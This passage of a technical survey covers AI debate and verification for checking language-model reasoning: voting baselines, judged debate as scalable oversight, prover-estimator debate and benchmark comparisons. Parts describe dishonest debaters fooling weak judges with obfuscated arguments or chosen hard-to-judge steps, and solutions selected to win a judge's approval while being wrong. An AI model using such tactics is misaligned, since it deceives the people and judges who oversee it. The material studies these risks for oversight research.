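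The improvement has to be large for debate to match voting. Suppose agents start at 60% accuracy, and training teaches them to correct 30% of their wrong answers and abandon 5% of their correct ones. After one exchange, each agent is right with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 69%, which is about the same as the 68.3% for a vote over five independent answers. A final vote among the agents may add a little more, depending on how often they are still wrong together.

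Training for debate may also make a model better at solving problems alone, which also helps voting. If first answers improve from 60% to 70% correct, a majority vote over five of them is right 83.7% of the time. With the same rates of correction and abandonment, a single agent would be right 75.5% of the time after one exchange. A trained team may therefore beat a vote by the original model because its first answers are better. Showing that the exchange itself helps requires comparing the trained team with a vote over independent answers from the same trained model, on a matched budget.

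## Debate in which opponents argue before a judge

Agents that exchange answers can all settle on the same mistake. In judged debate, a separate judge decides the answer, and each debater gains by exposing the other's errors. The design is meant to let a weak judge supervise stronger models, so the main test is whether the judge correctly decides questions it could not answer alone.

### Halving a disputed computation

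Suppose Alice, one of two debaters, runs a computation of 1,024 steps and makes a mistake at step 700 that makes every later value wrong. A verifier that checks every step needs 1,024 checks. In a procedure that Irving and colleagues describe for simulations, her opponent Bob narrows down the error instead. Alice states the final value and the value after step 512. The value after step 512 is right, so Bob disputes the second half. Alice then states the value after step 768, which is wrong, so Bob disputes steps 513 to 768. Each round halves the disputed stretch:

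1,024 → 512 → 256 → 128 → 64 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

After ten rounds, Alice and Bob agree on the value after step 699 but disagree on the value after step 700. The judge runs only step 700 to see who is right. A computation of about a million steps would take only 20 rounds.

Debate saves work only for the judge. Bob has to know the correct value at each midpoint, so he may have to run the whole computation himself. If a program can check every step with little compute, there is no reason to hold a debate. Debate is useful when the judge's time is scarce, for example because the judge is a person.

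A judge who checks one step also has fewer chances to make a mistake than a verifier who checks 1,024. However, Bob chooses which step the judge sees. If he knows of a step that the judge always gets wrong, he can choose it and make the judge reject a correct computation.

The procedure also requires an opponent who can find the error. If Bob picks the half containing the error 90% of the time in each round, he reaches the wrong step in only 35% of debates. If he guesses, his chance is 1 in 1,024, the same as checking one step at random. Irving and colleagues therefore assume debaters of roughly equal strength and suggest using the same model for both.

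Alice must also commit to intermediate claims that Bob can dispute. This is easy for a computation, where each claim is a value, but harder for a proof in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. If one debater claims that a lemma contains the first mistake, that debater has accepted everything before it and can't keep switching to new objections. The dispute narrows to a single inference, and the judge may be able to see whether the conclusion follows from statements that both sides accept, even without knowing what all the terms mean. Whether people can do this reliably is an empirical question.

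The steps must also be deterministic. In a simulation that involves chance, a dishonest debater can choose outcomes that are plausible one at a time but not together. For example, heads is a normal result for any one coin toss, but 20 heads in a row has a probability of about one in a million.

In Irving and colleagues' only experiment, two search programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing a total of six pixels to a judge. The judge was an image classifier that was 59.4% accurate when it saw six random pixels. The honest program argued for the correct digit and its opponent for a wrong one. The honest program won 88.9% of the games when its opponent had to name a digit in advance, but only 74.4% when the opponent could change its claim during the game.

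### Written proofs and optimal debates

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, to compare a debate with a written proof. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They then ask which yes-or-no questions the program can settle with different kinds of help.

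| What the judge receives | Questions it can settle |
|---|---|
| The question alone | P |
| One written proof | NP |
| An optimal debate of polynomial length | PSPACE |

NP contains the questions for which every "yes" answer has a proof that the judge can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it is larger, though nobody has proved this.

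With a written proof, the answer is yes if there is a text x for which the judge's program H returns yes on question q:

there is an x such that H(q, x) = yes

In a debate, Alice needs a first statement that works whatever Bob replies, then a second that works whatever he replies next, and so on:

there is an x₁ such that for every y₁ there is an x₂ such that … H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, …) = yes

A written proof of the same claim might have to answer every possible objection in advance. Two possible objections at each of 50 turns would produce about a quadrillion lines of argument. A debate follows only one of these lines, but if both sides play optimally, its outcome shows which side would win if the whole tree of arguments were examined.

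A complete formal proof of reasonable length is like the NP case, because a checker can verify it from the text alone, without an opponent. Debate has a theoretical advantage when the full argument is too long to write out or check.

Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only", and the results show little about language models. Optimal play can require an infeasible amount of computation. For example, two debaters could settle how many primes there are below a 200-bit number by repeatedly halving the range, until the judge only has to check whether a single number is prime. But the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^100 operations, so no real debater could give the correct counts. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable judge exists for each problem, not that a particular person or model is suitable. A language model acting as judge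 may misread an argument or prefer one because it sounds confident.

The theorem also does not show that training leads to optimal play. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both agents learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. One agent then starts lying again and wins.

### Obfuscated arguments

Even a capable opponent may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. In an obfuscated argument, neither debater can locate the flaw with a feasible amount of computation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the researcher Beth Barnes. A quick test shows that the product of two random primes, each hundreds of digits long, is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time.

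Alice claims that a number is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that at least one of these claims is false. To win, he must pick a range that contains a factor, then a smaller range within it, and so on until he names a factor. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the general problem, in which a debater in Bob's position can do no better than guess at random.

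A long proof of a false theorem can have the same structure. A counterexample shows that some line of the proof must be wrong, without showing which one. If the judge can check the counterexample, Bob should present it instead of searching for the line. Likewise, in the example with primes, he could ask the judge to run the test. Obfuscation is most harmful when Bob's reason for doubting the conclusion is too complicated for the judge to assess.

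Changing the burden of proof doesn't solve the problem. If an argument stands until someone finds a flaw, Alice can win with a false one. If the judge distrusts any argument with many parts, correct arguments fail too. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a dishonest debater can use obfuscation to force a draw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in Barnes's earlier experiments.

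### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol in which Bob doesn't have to locate the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely they are to be true. Alice then picks one subclaim to examine further and declares whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right. The process repeats with that subclaim until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to decide. In each round Alice receives

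reward = weight × direction × (outcome − Bob's probability)

The direction is 1 if Alice declared the probability too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In the last round, the outcome is the judge's verdict. In earlier rounds, it is a random draw based on Bob's estimates for the next set of subclaims, so he loses if his estimates are inconsistent and Alice correctly predicts the direction. Later rounds have larger weights. Alice also receives a small reward at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's initial estimate.

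Suppose that one step in the 1,024-step computation is wrong and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives the whole computation a 0% chance of being right, each half 50%, each quarter 75%, and each single step 1,023/1,024. These estimates are consistent. If Alice leads the debate to a step that the judge finds correct, Bob's estimate for that step was off by less than 0.1 percentage points, so she gains almost nothing and Bob avoids defeat without finding the error.

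A dishonest Bob could give the same estimates for a correct computation. His estimate for the whole computation would then be completely wrong, but his estimate for each single step would still be nearly right, so he would lose almost nothing when the judge checks one. An honest Alice can still earn a reward, but how much depends on a property called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if

P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

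whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. If a conclusion instead requires all q subclaims to be true, a single error overturns it and ρ equals q.

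An honest prover with a ρ-stable argument d levels deep is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). In the halving example, ρ is 2 because both halves have to be correct, and d is 10, so the guarantee is 1/2,048. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows as ρ^d, which is 1,024 here, the same number as in ordinary recursive debate with an opponent who guesses. The protocol saves work when many pieces of evidence support a conclusion, but not when the conclusion depends on every step.

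Many mathematical proofs fail if any one step is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for less precise ones. Their solution to obfuscated arguments in mathematics may therefore be a proof assistant rather than a better debate protocol.

The protocol errs on the side of rejection. An honest prover may lose if it has only an unstable argument, but a dishonest prover can't benefit from instability on average over many questions, though it might on a single one. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists, and that it needs not much more computation than the prover if each claim has few subclaims. The construction in the proof requires the true answers, so nobody could use it to train an estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues present no experiments with language models. A revision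 dated July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

### Weak judges and a single adviser

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested judged debate on nine sets of 128 questions with two possible answers each. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, who argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with direct answering, in which the judge answered alone, and consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for one answer and the judge could ask it questions.

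On three of the nine tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped most judges on these tasks, but letting them read the article worked better. Five other tasks gave the debaters no extra information, so debate could help only if they reasoned better or knew more than the judge. In one, based on GSM8K problems, the judge chose between two short programs, only one of which computed the right answer. The others covered formal logic, academic subjects, common misconceptions and hard science questions. The table shows how debate compared with direct answering on these five tasks.

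| Judge | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | Lower |

The only clear improvement is weak evidence that debate helps. If debate made no difference, at least one of four independent tests would give a p-value this low about 14% of the time. The tests also pool the five tasks, so they don't establish a benefit for mathematics in particular.

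Debate consistently beat consultancy, but Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed the adviser would have been right only 50% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of human judges' errors under consultancy arise because the adviser obscures the relevant evidence.

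Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would choose itself. On the five tasks without an article, this answer was correct 84% of the time, so a judge could score 84% by always agreeing. Judges agreed too readily and caught few of the adviser's mistakes. When the same model faced an opponent, judges caught many more of its mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers. Debate didn't make verdicts more accurate overall, but it is more useful than a single adviser if the main concern is that a strong model will mislead its judge.

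The judge was often at fault when debate failed. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on formal logic in which the strongest judge chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument. Three rounds of debate were no better than one, so the benefit expected from the halving example did not appear. However, the debates were free-form and didn't require the debaters to narrow the dispute step by step.

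These results come from 2024 models that had not been trained to debate or to judge debates. The debaters had also been trained to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending wrong answers.

### Selecting solutions that win debates

Developers can use debates to train a proposer even if the judge is sometimes wrong, as long as rewarding the proposer for winning also leads it to give correct solutions more often. In a 2026 study posted on the forum LessWrong, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested this link between winning and correctness without training, by selecting solutions that did well in debates.

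The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the debaters and Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open-weight model, as the judge. For each question, the proposer wrote 50 solutions and a critic wrote 50 critiques of each one. In a longer version, the proposer also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique. This version took over 52,000 model calls and cost about $500 per question. The judge then estimated the probability that each solution was correct after reading it with a critique and, in the longer version, a rebuttal.

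The selection method is a nested best-of-N. It scores each solution by how well it does against its critiques, then favours the solutions with the highest scores. The invented scores below show how this might work for two solutions to the chest problem. One critique of the wrong solution is vague, while the other points out that 245 is not twice 140.

| Solution | Judge alone | First critique | Second critique | Average | Lowest |
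|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 (wrong) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 595 (correct) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Without critiques, the judge prefers the wrong solution. The correct solution wins whether the procedure averages the scores over the critiques, as it does with an ordinary critic, or uses the lowest score, which represents a critic that has found its most damaging objection.

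Arcadia Alignment can vary the strength of selection for each side separately. If best-of-n draws its n solutions with replacement from a pool of N, it selects the solution ranked i-th from the bottom with probability

(i / N)^n − ((i − 1) / N)^n

With N = 50, the top solution has an 18% chance of selection when n = 10 and a 33% chance when n = 20.

The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) and miniF2F (competition problems stated in Lean). Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 solved in more than 5% but at most 60% of attempts. Tests or reference answers showed whether each selected solution was correct. On the Lean problems, the judge had to predict whether a proof would compile, although the compiler could have checked this directly.

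Selecting for the judge's approval alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles. On the programming problems, the selected solutions convinced the judge more often but were less often correct, the same kind of exploitation that appeared when provers trained against a fixed verifier. Adding a critic countered this exploitation and raised accuracy. A rebuttal round raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean problems.

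Making the critic stronger had no clear effect on overall accuracy. In a follow-up analysis, most of the benefit came from averaging the judge's scores over many critiques, and little came from finding the most damaging one. Stronger critiques seemed to help only in programming with rebuttals, where the uncertainty was too large to confirm an effect. The benefit from averaging resembles that of sampling several verdicts from an ordinary verifier, and it doesn't show that the critic has to be trained as an opponent.

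Stronger critiques helped on half of the ten programming problems, mostly by giving a specific input on which the solution failed. One problem asked for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point in a network. For a centre joined to two other points, the proposer's formula gave 6 and the critique's answer was 4. The judge relied on the critique and gave the solution no chance of being correct. The formula was wrong, but the correct number is 5, not 4. The first move reaches one of the outer points, the second returns to the centre, and reaching the other outer point takes three more moves on average.

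To test whether debate helped only because it used more text, Arcadia Alignment let the proposer think for as many tokens as the longest debate transcript contained. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, while extra thinking worked better on the Lean problems. However, the budgets were not matched, because the control matched the length of only one transcript, while each solution's score in the debates drew on 50 critiques and, in the longer version, 1,000 rebuttals.

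The debaters did not reason privately before they wrote. Critics often raised several false objections before reaching a real one, which may have made the judge distrust them. The judge normally gave its verdict in a single word, though letting it reason first changed little on the programming problems. A second set of 30 randomly selected questions showed similar trends, but both sets are small. Selection also works on one question at a time, so it can't show whether a proposer trained on many debates would learn a general way to fool the judge.

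## What debate and verification each add, and how they are combined

Verification and debate can overlap, as in Arcadia Alignment's experiments, so the table compares only the standard form of each design.

| | Selection by a verifier | Revision loop | Exchange debate | Judged debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | One proposer, many samples | One proposer, one version at a time | Every agent | Two debaters with opposing answers |
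| Who criticises | The verifier | The verifier | The other agents | The opponent |
| Fixed roles | Yes | Yes | No, every agent proposes and criticises | Yes |
| What counts as evidence | A score or verdict on each solution | A list of errors | Other agents' solutions, and how many agree | Arguments the judge can follow |
| Who decides | The verifier | The verifier | A majority vote | The judge |
| When it stops | After N samples, or once one passes | Once a version passes, or at a limit | After a set number of rounds | After a set number of rounds |
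| Can decline to answer | Yes, if nothing passes | Yes, if nothing passes | Only with an added rule | Only with an added rule |
| Typical failure | The verifier overrates an unusual wrong solution | One of many wrong versions passes | Agents settle on a shared mistake | The judge misreads the argument, or nobody can find the flaw |

A proposer-verifier loop can easily decline to answer, because it has nothing to return if no solution passes the verifier. This is why Aletheia gave no answer to most of the Erdős problems. A debate that ends in a vote nearly always produces a winner, so it can decline only under an extra rule, such as answering only when all agents agree.

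### Gains and losses compared with a vote

Zhao and colleagues give an exact formula for how much a debate improves on a majority vote over the agents' first answers. They sort problems into three groups. On some, the vote is already right. On others, the vote is wrong although at least one agent has the right answer, and the share of these problems is the recoverable headroom H. On the rest, no agent has the right answer. The gain in accuracy is

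gain = H × R + Pr(no correct proposal) × I − Pr(vote correct) × L

where R is the share of the headroom that the debate recovers, I is the share of problems without a correct proposal that it still gets right in the end, and L is the share of correct votes that it turns into wrong answers.

Suppose the vote is correct on 70% of problems, the headroom is 15%, and no agent has the right answer on the remaining 15%. With R = 0.4, I = 0.05 and L = 0.05,

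gain = 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.05 − 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.0325

or 3.25 percentage points. If L rises to 0.10, the gain becomes a loss of 0.25 points. A small change in L matters this much because it applies to the largest group of problems.

The same rates can therefore improve results on hard problems and worsen them on easy ones. The next table keeps R, I and L at their original values and changes only the invented mix of problems.

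| Problems | Vote correct | Headroom | No correct proposal | Recovered | Newly found | Lost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 10% | 70% | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | +6.5 |
| Medium | 70% | 15% | 15% | 6.0 | 0.75 | 3.5 | +3.25 |
| Easy | 94% | 2% | 4% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.7 | −3.7 |

On the easy problems, the debate breaks even only if it spoils fewer than about 1.1% of correct votes, which helps explain why debate often does worse than voting on GSM8K. On hard problems, real agents would probably recover and discover fewer answers, so the +6.5 is optimistic.

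Zhao and colleagues derived the formula for debate, but it also holds for a verifier that starts from the same proposals. A verifier that only selects has I = 0, because it can't return an answer that nobody proposed. On the medium problems, it would gain 2.5 points with the same R and L, and a perfect verifier would gain the full 15. A revision loop can raise I, since an error report may lead the proposer to an answer outside the first set. On the hard problems, an I of 0.05 adds almost as much as recovering 40% of the headroom, which is a good reason to use revision on olympiad problems rather than school problems.

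A verifier can lower L by overriding the vote only when its scores differ sharply, but it then recovers less of the headroom. On the chest problem, for example, the weighted vote kept the wrong total.

Proofs cannot be put to a majority vote, but one proof chosen at random can serve as the baseline instead. H is then the share of problems on which that proof is wrong and another proof in the set is right. A proof assistant comes close to R = 1 and L = 0 here if the proofs are already in its formal language and the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

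The formula only sorts outcomes after the fact, so it can't predict R, I and L. Its baseline is a vote over the first answers alone, so a positive gain does not show that debate beats a vote with the same budget.

### How a correct minority can win

In the no-drift model, an answer gains weight only from the number of agents that give it, so a correct minority has no advantage. Zhao and colleagues add a second kind of weight, W, for evidence that an answer is right. The correct answer then overtakes the most popular wrong one if

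W(correct) − W(wrong) > weight(wrong) − weight(correct)

where the weights on the right come from the number of agents and from the model's initial leanings. If three agents answer 560 on the chest problem, one answers 595 and the model has no initial leaning, the evidence for 595 has to be worth over two votes more than the evidence for 560.

Weaker evidence can increase the correct answer's share of the weight without changing the outcome. Suppose checking adds a total weight of 4, with 40% of it on the correct answer, 595. Its share rises from 25% to 32.5%, but 560 still wins. The correct answer's share rises whenever it receives a larger share of the new weight than it had of the old.

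To test whether real agents respond to evidence, Zhao and colleagues kept the proposed answers fixed and varied only the messages that an agent received. In one test, they took correct and incorrect explanations of equal length and removed every mention of an answer. The agent favoured the right answer more after reading correct explanations than after reading incorrect ones, with both models and on both sets of questions. The average differences in log odds ranged from 2.0 to 5.5, which multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 7 to 240. Agents that merely counted votes would show no difference, although an explanation can still point to an answer without naming it.

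In another test, three short messages supporting the correct answer raised accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%. This is weaker evidence that agents check what they read, because agents that just follow others would also improve when every message is right. Both tests used multiple-choice questions on science and academic subjects, so they don't show how well agents check a mathematical derivation.

### Debate against a vote over 20 answers

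Zhao and colleagues also compared debate with voting on a matched budget. The vote used 20 independent answers. In the debates, four agents had written a total of 16 answers by the end of the third exchange, but had also read parts of one another's solutions. A majority vote then decided the result. The table gives the scores for 739 problems from AMC12, an American high-school contest, and 300 from MATH. The average also covers science questions and five academic subjects.

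| Model | Test | Vote, 20 answers | Plain debate | Debate with a varied team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | AMC12 | 91.20% | 92.69% | 92.29% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 92.33% | 91.67% | 92.67% |
| Qwen3-4B | Average of eight tests | 71.58% | 74.79% | 76.22% |
| OLMo-3-7B | AMC12 | 87.01% | 86.33% | 84.03% |
| OLMo-3-7B | MATH | 88.33% | 85.33% | 84.00% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Average of eight tests | 58.24% | 60.12% | 61.53% |

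Most of the average gain comes from outside mathematics. With Qwen3-4B, plain debate solved about 11 more AMC12 problems than the vote and two fewer MATH problems. With OLMo-3-7B, it scored lower than the vote on both. Debate's 3.2-point lead in the Qwen average comes mainly from a test of only 60 moral questions, where debate scored 50% and the vote scored 30%. Without that test, the lead falls to 0.8 points.

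The result on moral questions is also unstable. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the Qwen debates with five random seeds, plain debate averaged 67.7% on these questions, far above the original 50%. They did not repeat the vote, so it is unclear how much of the original lead would remain.

The varied teams consist of slightly different versions of one model. Zhao and colleagues made 500 copies of Qwen, added a little random noise to each copy's parameters, and had all of them answer a set of practice questions. They then built a team of four so that, on as many questions as possible, at least one member gave an answer that many of the copies supported. This increases the chance that a team member proposes the right answer. In the repeated runs, the varied teams beat plain debate by about one point on average over the eight tests. On the mathematics tests, the difference was less than one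 point in either direction. Testing the Qwen copies took 27 to 110 GPU hours per dataset, which the matched budget doesn't include.

Measurements of H, R, I and L show why the gains are small. On five benchmarks with Qwen3-4B, a vote over the four first answers was right 75.7% of the time, and the headroom was 7.4%. Plain debate recovered 53% of that headroom, found the right answer on 9.9% of the problems where nobody had proposed it, and changed 5.0% of the correct votes to wrong answers. As shares of all problems, these are gains of about 4.0 and 1.7 points and a loss of 3.8 points, so debate lost two thirds of what it gained. The net gain of 1.9 points differs from the measured 2.3 because the formula is exact for each benchmark but not for averages across benchmarks.

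Debates also discard correct answers that a verifier could have used. Averaged over four kinds of team, the headroom fell from 7.9% before the exchange to 1.1% after five rounds, while the share of unanimous teams rose from 66% to 96%. Only 2.1 points of this 6.8-point fall came from a more accurate vote, and the other 4.7 came from a drop in the share of problems on which any agent still had the right answer. On MATH with OLMo-3-7B, all four teams began with headroom of 3.3% to 6.3%, yet finished slightly below the accuracy of their initial vote.

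A judge might be able to recover the headroom without any exchange. When Zhao and colleagues applied a judge directly to the first answers, accuracy rose only from 76.1% to 76.5%, compared with 78.5% when they applied it after three exchanges. However, the judge acted only when the vote was tied, which happened on 8.8% of problems, so it could not select a correct answer that had lost the vote three to one. The control shows that debate improves accuracy more than breaking ties does, but not that it improves accuracy more than a verifier that scores every first answer.

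### A debate that calls a verifier

Evidence from outside the group can keep agents from settling on a shared mistake. *DynaDebate* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gets this evidence from a verifier that writes and runs code when the agents disagree.

Before the debate, a separate agent lists up to three methods for solving the problem, and each of three debaters starts with one of them. If there are fewer methods than debaters, some share a method. The debaters then read one another's solutions and look for the exact step that fails, rather than comparing final answers. If they remain divided, the verifier writes a Python program to solve the problem, compares the output with the debaters' answers and gives each debater feedback, which becomes part of the next round's discussion. The verifier has no veto, so the agents can still vote for an answer that its program contradicts.

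Li and colleagues removed one part at a time to measure what each contributes. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on 500 problems from MATH and the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME.

| Method | MATH | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 78.0% | 23.3% |
| One answer, with Python | 77.2% | not tested |
| Majority vote | 81.6% | 16.7% |
| Exchange debate, Du and colleagues' procedure | 79.0% | 26.7% |
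| DynaDebate | 83.8% | 36.7% |
| DynaDebate without the verifier | 81.8% | 23.3% |
| DynaDebate without assigned methods | 81.4% | 16.7% |
| DynaDebate without step-by-step criticism | 79.4% | 30.0% |

On MATH, DynaDebate without its verifier does about as well as a majority vote, and the verifier adds two points, or ten problems. Giving Python to an agent working alone did not improve its results, so access to the tool doesn't explain the gain. The verifier may help because it receives the conflicting answers and can write a program to check the points of disagreement. No experiment combined a majority vote with the same verifier, so the results don't show whether the verifier needs the debate.

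DynaDebate with and without the verifier differ by only four problems on AIME, where the results look more dramatic. These results also depend heavily on the setup. Accuracy was 36.7% with three agents and two rounds, 23.3% with four agents, and 26.7% after a third round. Li and colleagues report the best of these settings on the same 30 problems used to compare them, which tends to exaggerate the benefit.

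The token budgets are also unequal. On MATH, DynaDebate used about 18,100 tokens per problem. The first round of the ordinary debate, equivalent to a vote over three independent answers, scored 81.6% with about 3,000. With DynaDebate's budget, a vote could therefore use around 18 answers.

One problem from the study shows how assigning methods can give debate more room to improve the answer. The task is to count the values that 2·3·4·5 + 1 can take when parentheses are added but nothing is reordered. There are four: 121, 122, 126 and 144. In the ordinary debate, the three agents first counted 2, 2 and 3 values, all wrong, and settled on 3. In DynaDebate, where the agents started with different methods, they first counted 4, 3 and 2. After the exchange, a second agent adopted the correct count, which won the vote two to one, while the third switched from one wrong count to another.

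### A verifier that questions the proposer

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) combine the back-and-forth of a debate with the fixed roles of a proposer-verifier loop. They call this prover-verifier deliberation. Its main purpose is to decide which answers are safe to report, not to raise accuracy on all questions.

The proposer gives an answer, a short argument and three to five claims that a reader can check separately. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the claim it finds most doubtful. On the chest problem, it might accept the 140 rubies and challenge the claim of 245 emeralds. The proposer must then defend that claim or change its answer, and the verifier decides again. If the verifier has not accepted an answer after 12 turns, the attempt counts as rejected.

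An answer counts as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the proposer never changed it. If the proposer corrected 560 to 595 under questioning, the total would be right but would still count as uncertain, because the change may be a sign of guessing.

The mathematical evidence comes from 89 questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of expert-level problems. With GPT-5.5 as the proposer and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, the protocol marked 67% of the answers as reliable. Of these, 76.7% were correct, compared with 27.6% of the remaining answers.

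A weak verifier can reverse the signal. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the proposer and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier, answers marked as reliable were correct 15.2% of the time across the whole exam, compared with about 22% for the others. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not assess. Detecting the reversal requires knowing which answers were correct, so a user could do it only on a test set, although Sedoc and colleagues describe it as a warning sign that needs no reference answers.

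### A debate that serves as the verifier

A debate can also act as the verifier and judge a solution that someone else wrote. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VeRA* while generating new versions of benchmark problems. They needed to know whether a proposed answer was correct, since a wrong one would become a wrong label in the benchmark.

They collected 195 candidate answers to 58 hard competition problems, with one correct answer per problem and 137 wrong ones in total. In the baseline, GPT-5.2 judged each answer once. In the debate, five copies of the same model had different tasks:

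- checking the algebra and the formal consistency of the argument
- checking whether each theorem applies
- solving the problem independently
- testing boundary cases and claims of optimality
- checking results with numerical or symbolic calculations

Each agent must say whether the evidence supports the answer, refutes it or is insufficient, so that doubt doesn't count as a refutation. In every round, the agents respond to an opposing claim and run a new check. The debate lasts up to five rounds but can end after two if all five agents agree. The system accepts an answer only if at least three agents say that the evidence supports it.

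| Average over three runs | One judge | Five-agent debate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers that were correct | 55.1% | 92.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 137 | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Correct answers rejected, out of 58 | 27.7 | 21.0 |
| Problems with every candidate judged correctly, out of 58 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Debate reduced both false acceptances and false rejections, whereas telling a single verifier to be stricter usually reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. The reduction in false acceptances would matter most where correct answers are rare. If only 2% of candidates were correct and the error rates stayed the same, 5.6% of the answers accepted by the single judge would be correct, compared with 37% of those accepted by the debate.

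The comparison is uneven because the debate makes 10 to 25 calls per answer and the baseline makes only one. A fairer baseline would take a majority vote over several separate judgements. If the single judge's errors were independent, a vote of five would cut false acceptances from 18% of wrong answers to about 4%, close to the debate's 2%. It would still reject about 46% of correct answers, compared with 36% for the debate. The debate's lower rate of false rejections is therefore better evidence that it adds something beyond repetition. Some of that benefit may come from giving the agents five different tasks rather than from their exchange, since an agent that solves the problem independently would be useful even if the agents never communicated.

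Zhang and Xiong (2025), in *Debate4MATH*, used debates to train a verifier instead of debating every new solution. Their agents debate how much each step contributes to a solution, and the step's label depends on which side wins and how confident the judge is. The 46,000 labelled steps train a reward model, which is then used to train a proposer. The proposer reached 83.4% on GSM8K and 45.1% on MATH, which Zhang and Xiong report as 1.2% and 3.5% better than the best earlier methods. Newer models score far higher without any debate. In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B scored 94.3% on GSM8K with a single answer per problem.

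This approach runs the debates only during training, and each later check needs only the reward model. The labels depend on the judge, so when an argument misleads the judge, the reward model is trained on a wrong label. Math-Shepherd's labels have a different weakness, because they depend on how often a proposer can finish the solution correctly.

### Direct comparisons of a verifier and a debate

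Few studies compare a verifier with debate directly, and even fewer do so on mathematical problems with matched budgets. The closest mathematical test is Yang and colleagues' comparison of a reviewer pipeline with a group discussion. The discussion produced better results, but the two systems differed in too many ways to attribute them to debate itself.

Comparing verification and debate separately with voting gives only indirect evidence of how they compare with each other. Fadeeva and colleagues compared a verifier with voting, and Ferreira and colleagues compared debate with voting, but the two studies used different models and problems and measured resource use differently, so the difference between their results means little.

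Sedoc and colleagues ran both designs on the same 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, which cover science rather than mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the proposer in every method, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the verifier in the deliberation. Each method also marked some of its answers as reliable. The vote required all eight samples to agree, and the debate required all three agents to agree after two exchanges.

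| Method | Accuracy on all questions | Answers marked as reliable | Accuracy on those | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 8 samples | 83.3% | 72% | 91.5% | 8 |
| Exchange debate, 3 agents | 83.3% | 95% | 85.7% | 9 |
| Deliberation with a verifier | 76.8% | 77% | 84.2% | about 3 |
| Deliberation, at least one challenge | 79.8% | 65% | 89.9% | about 6 |

Debate was more accurate overall than both versions of deliberation, but it made more calls, and a plain vote matched its accuracy with one fewer call. The debating agents disagreed on only about ten questions, so their agreement was of little use for spotting doubtful answers. Deliberation flagged many more answers as doubtful. Requiring at least one challenge made the answers it accepted more accurate but took about twice as many calls.

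Sedoc and colleagues say that deliberation is about as reliable as an eight-sample vote and costs much less. The table supports the claim about cost better than the claim about reliability. The vote marked more answers as reliable than the stricter version of deliberation did, and a larger share of the answers it marked were correct.

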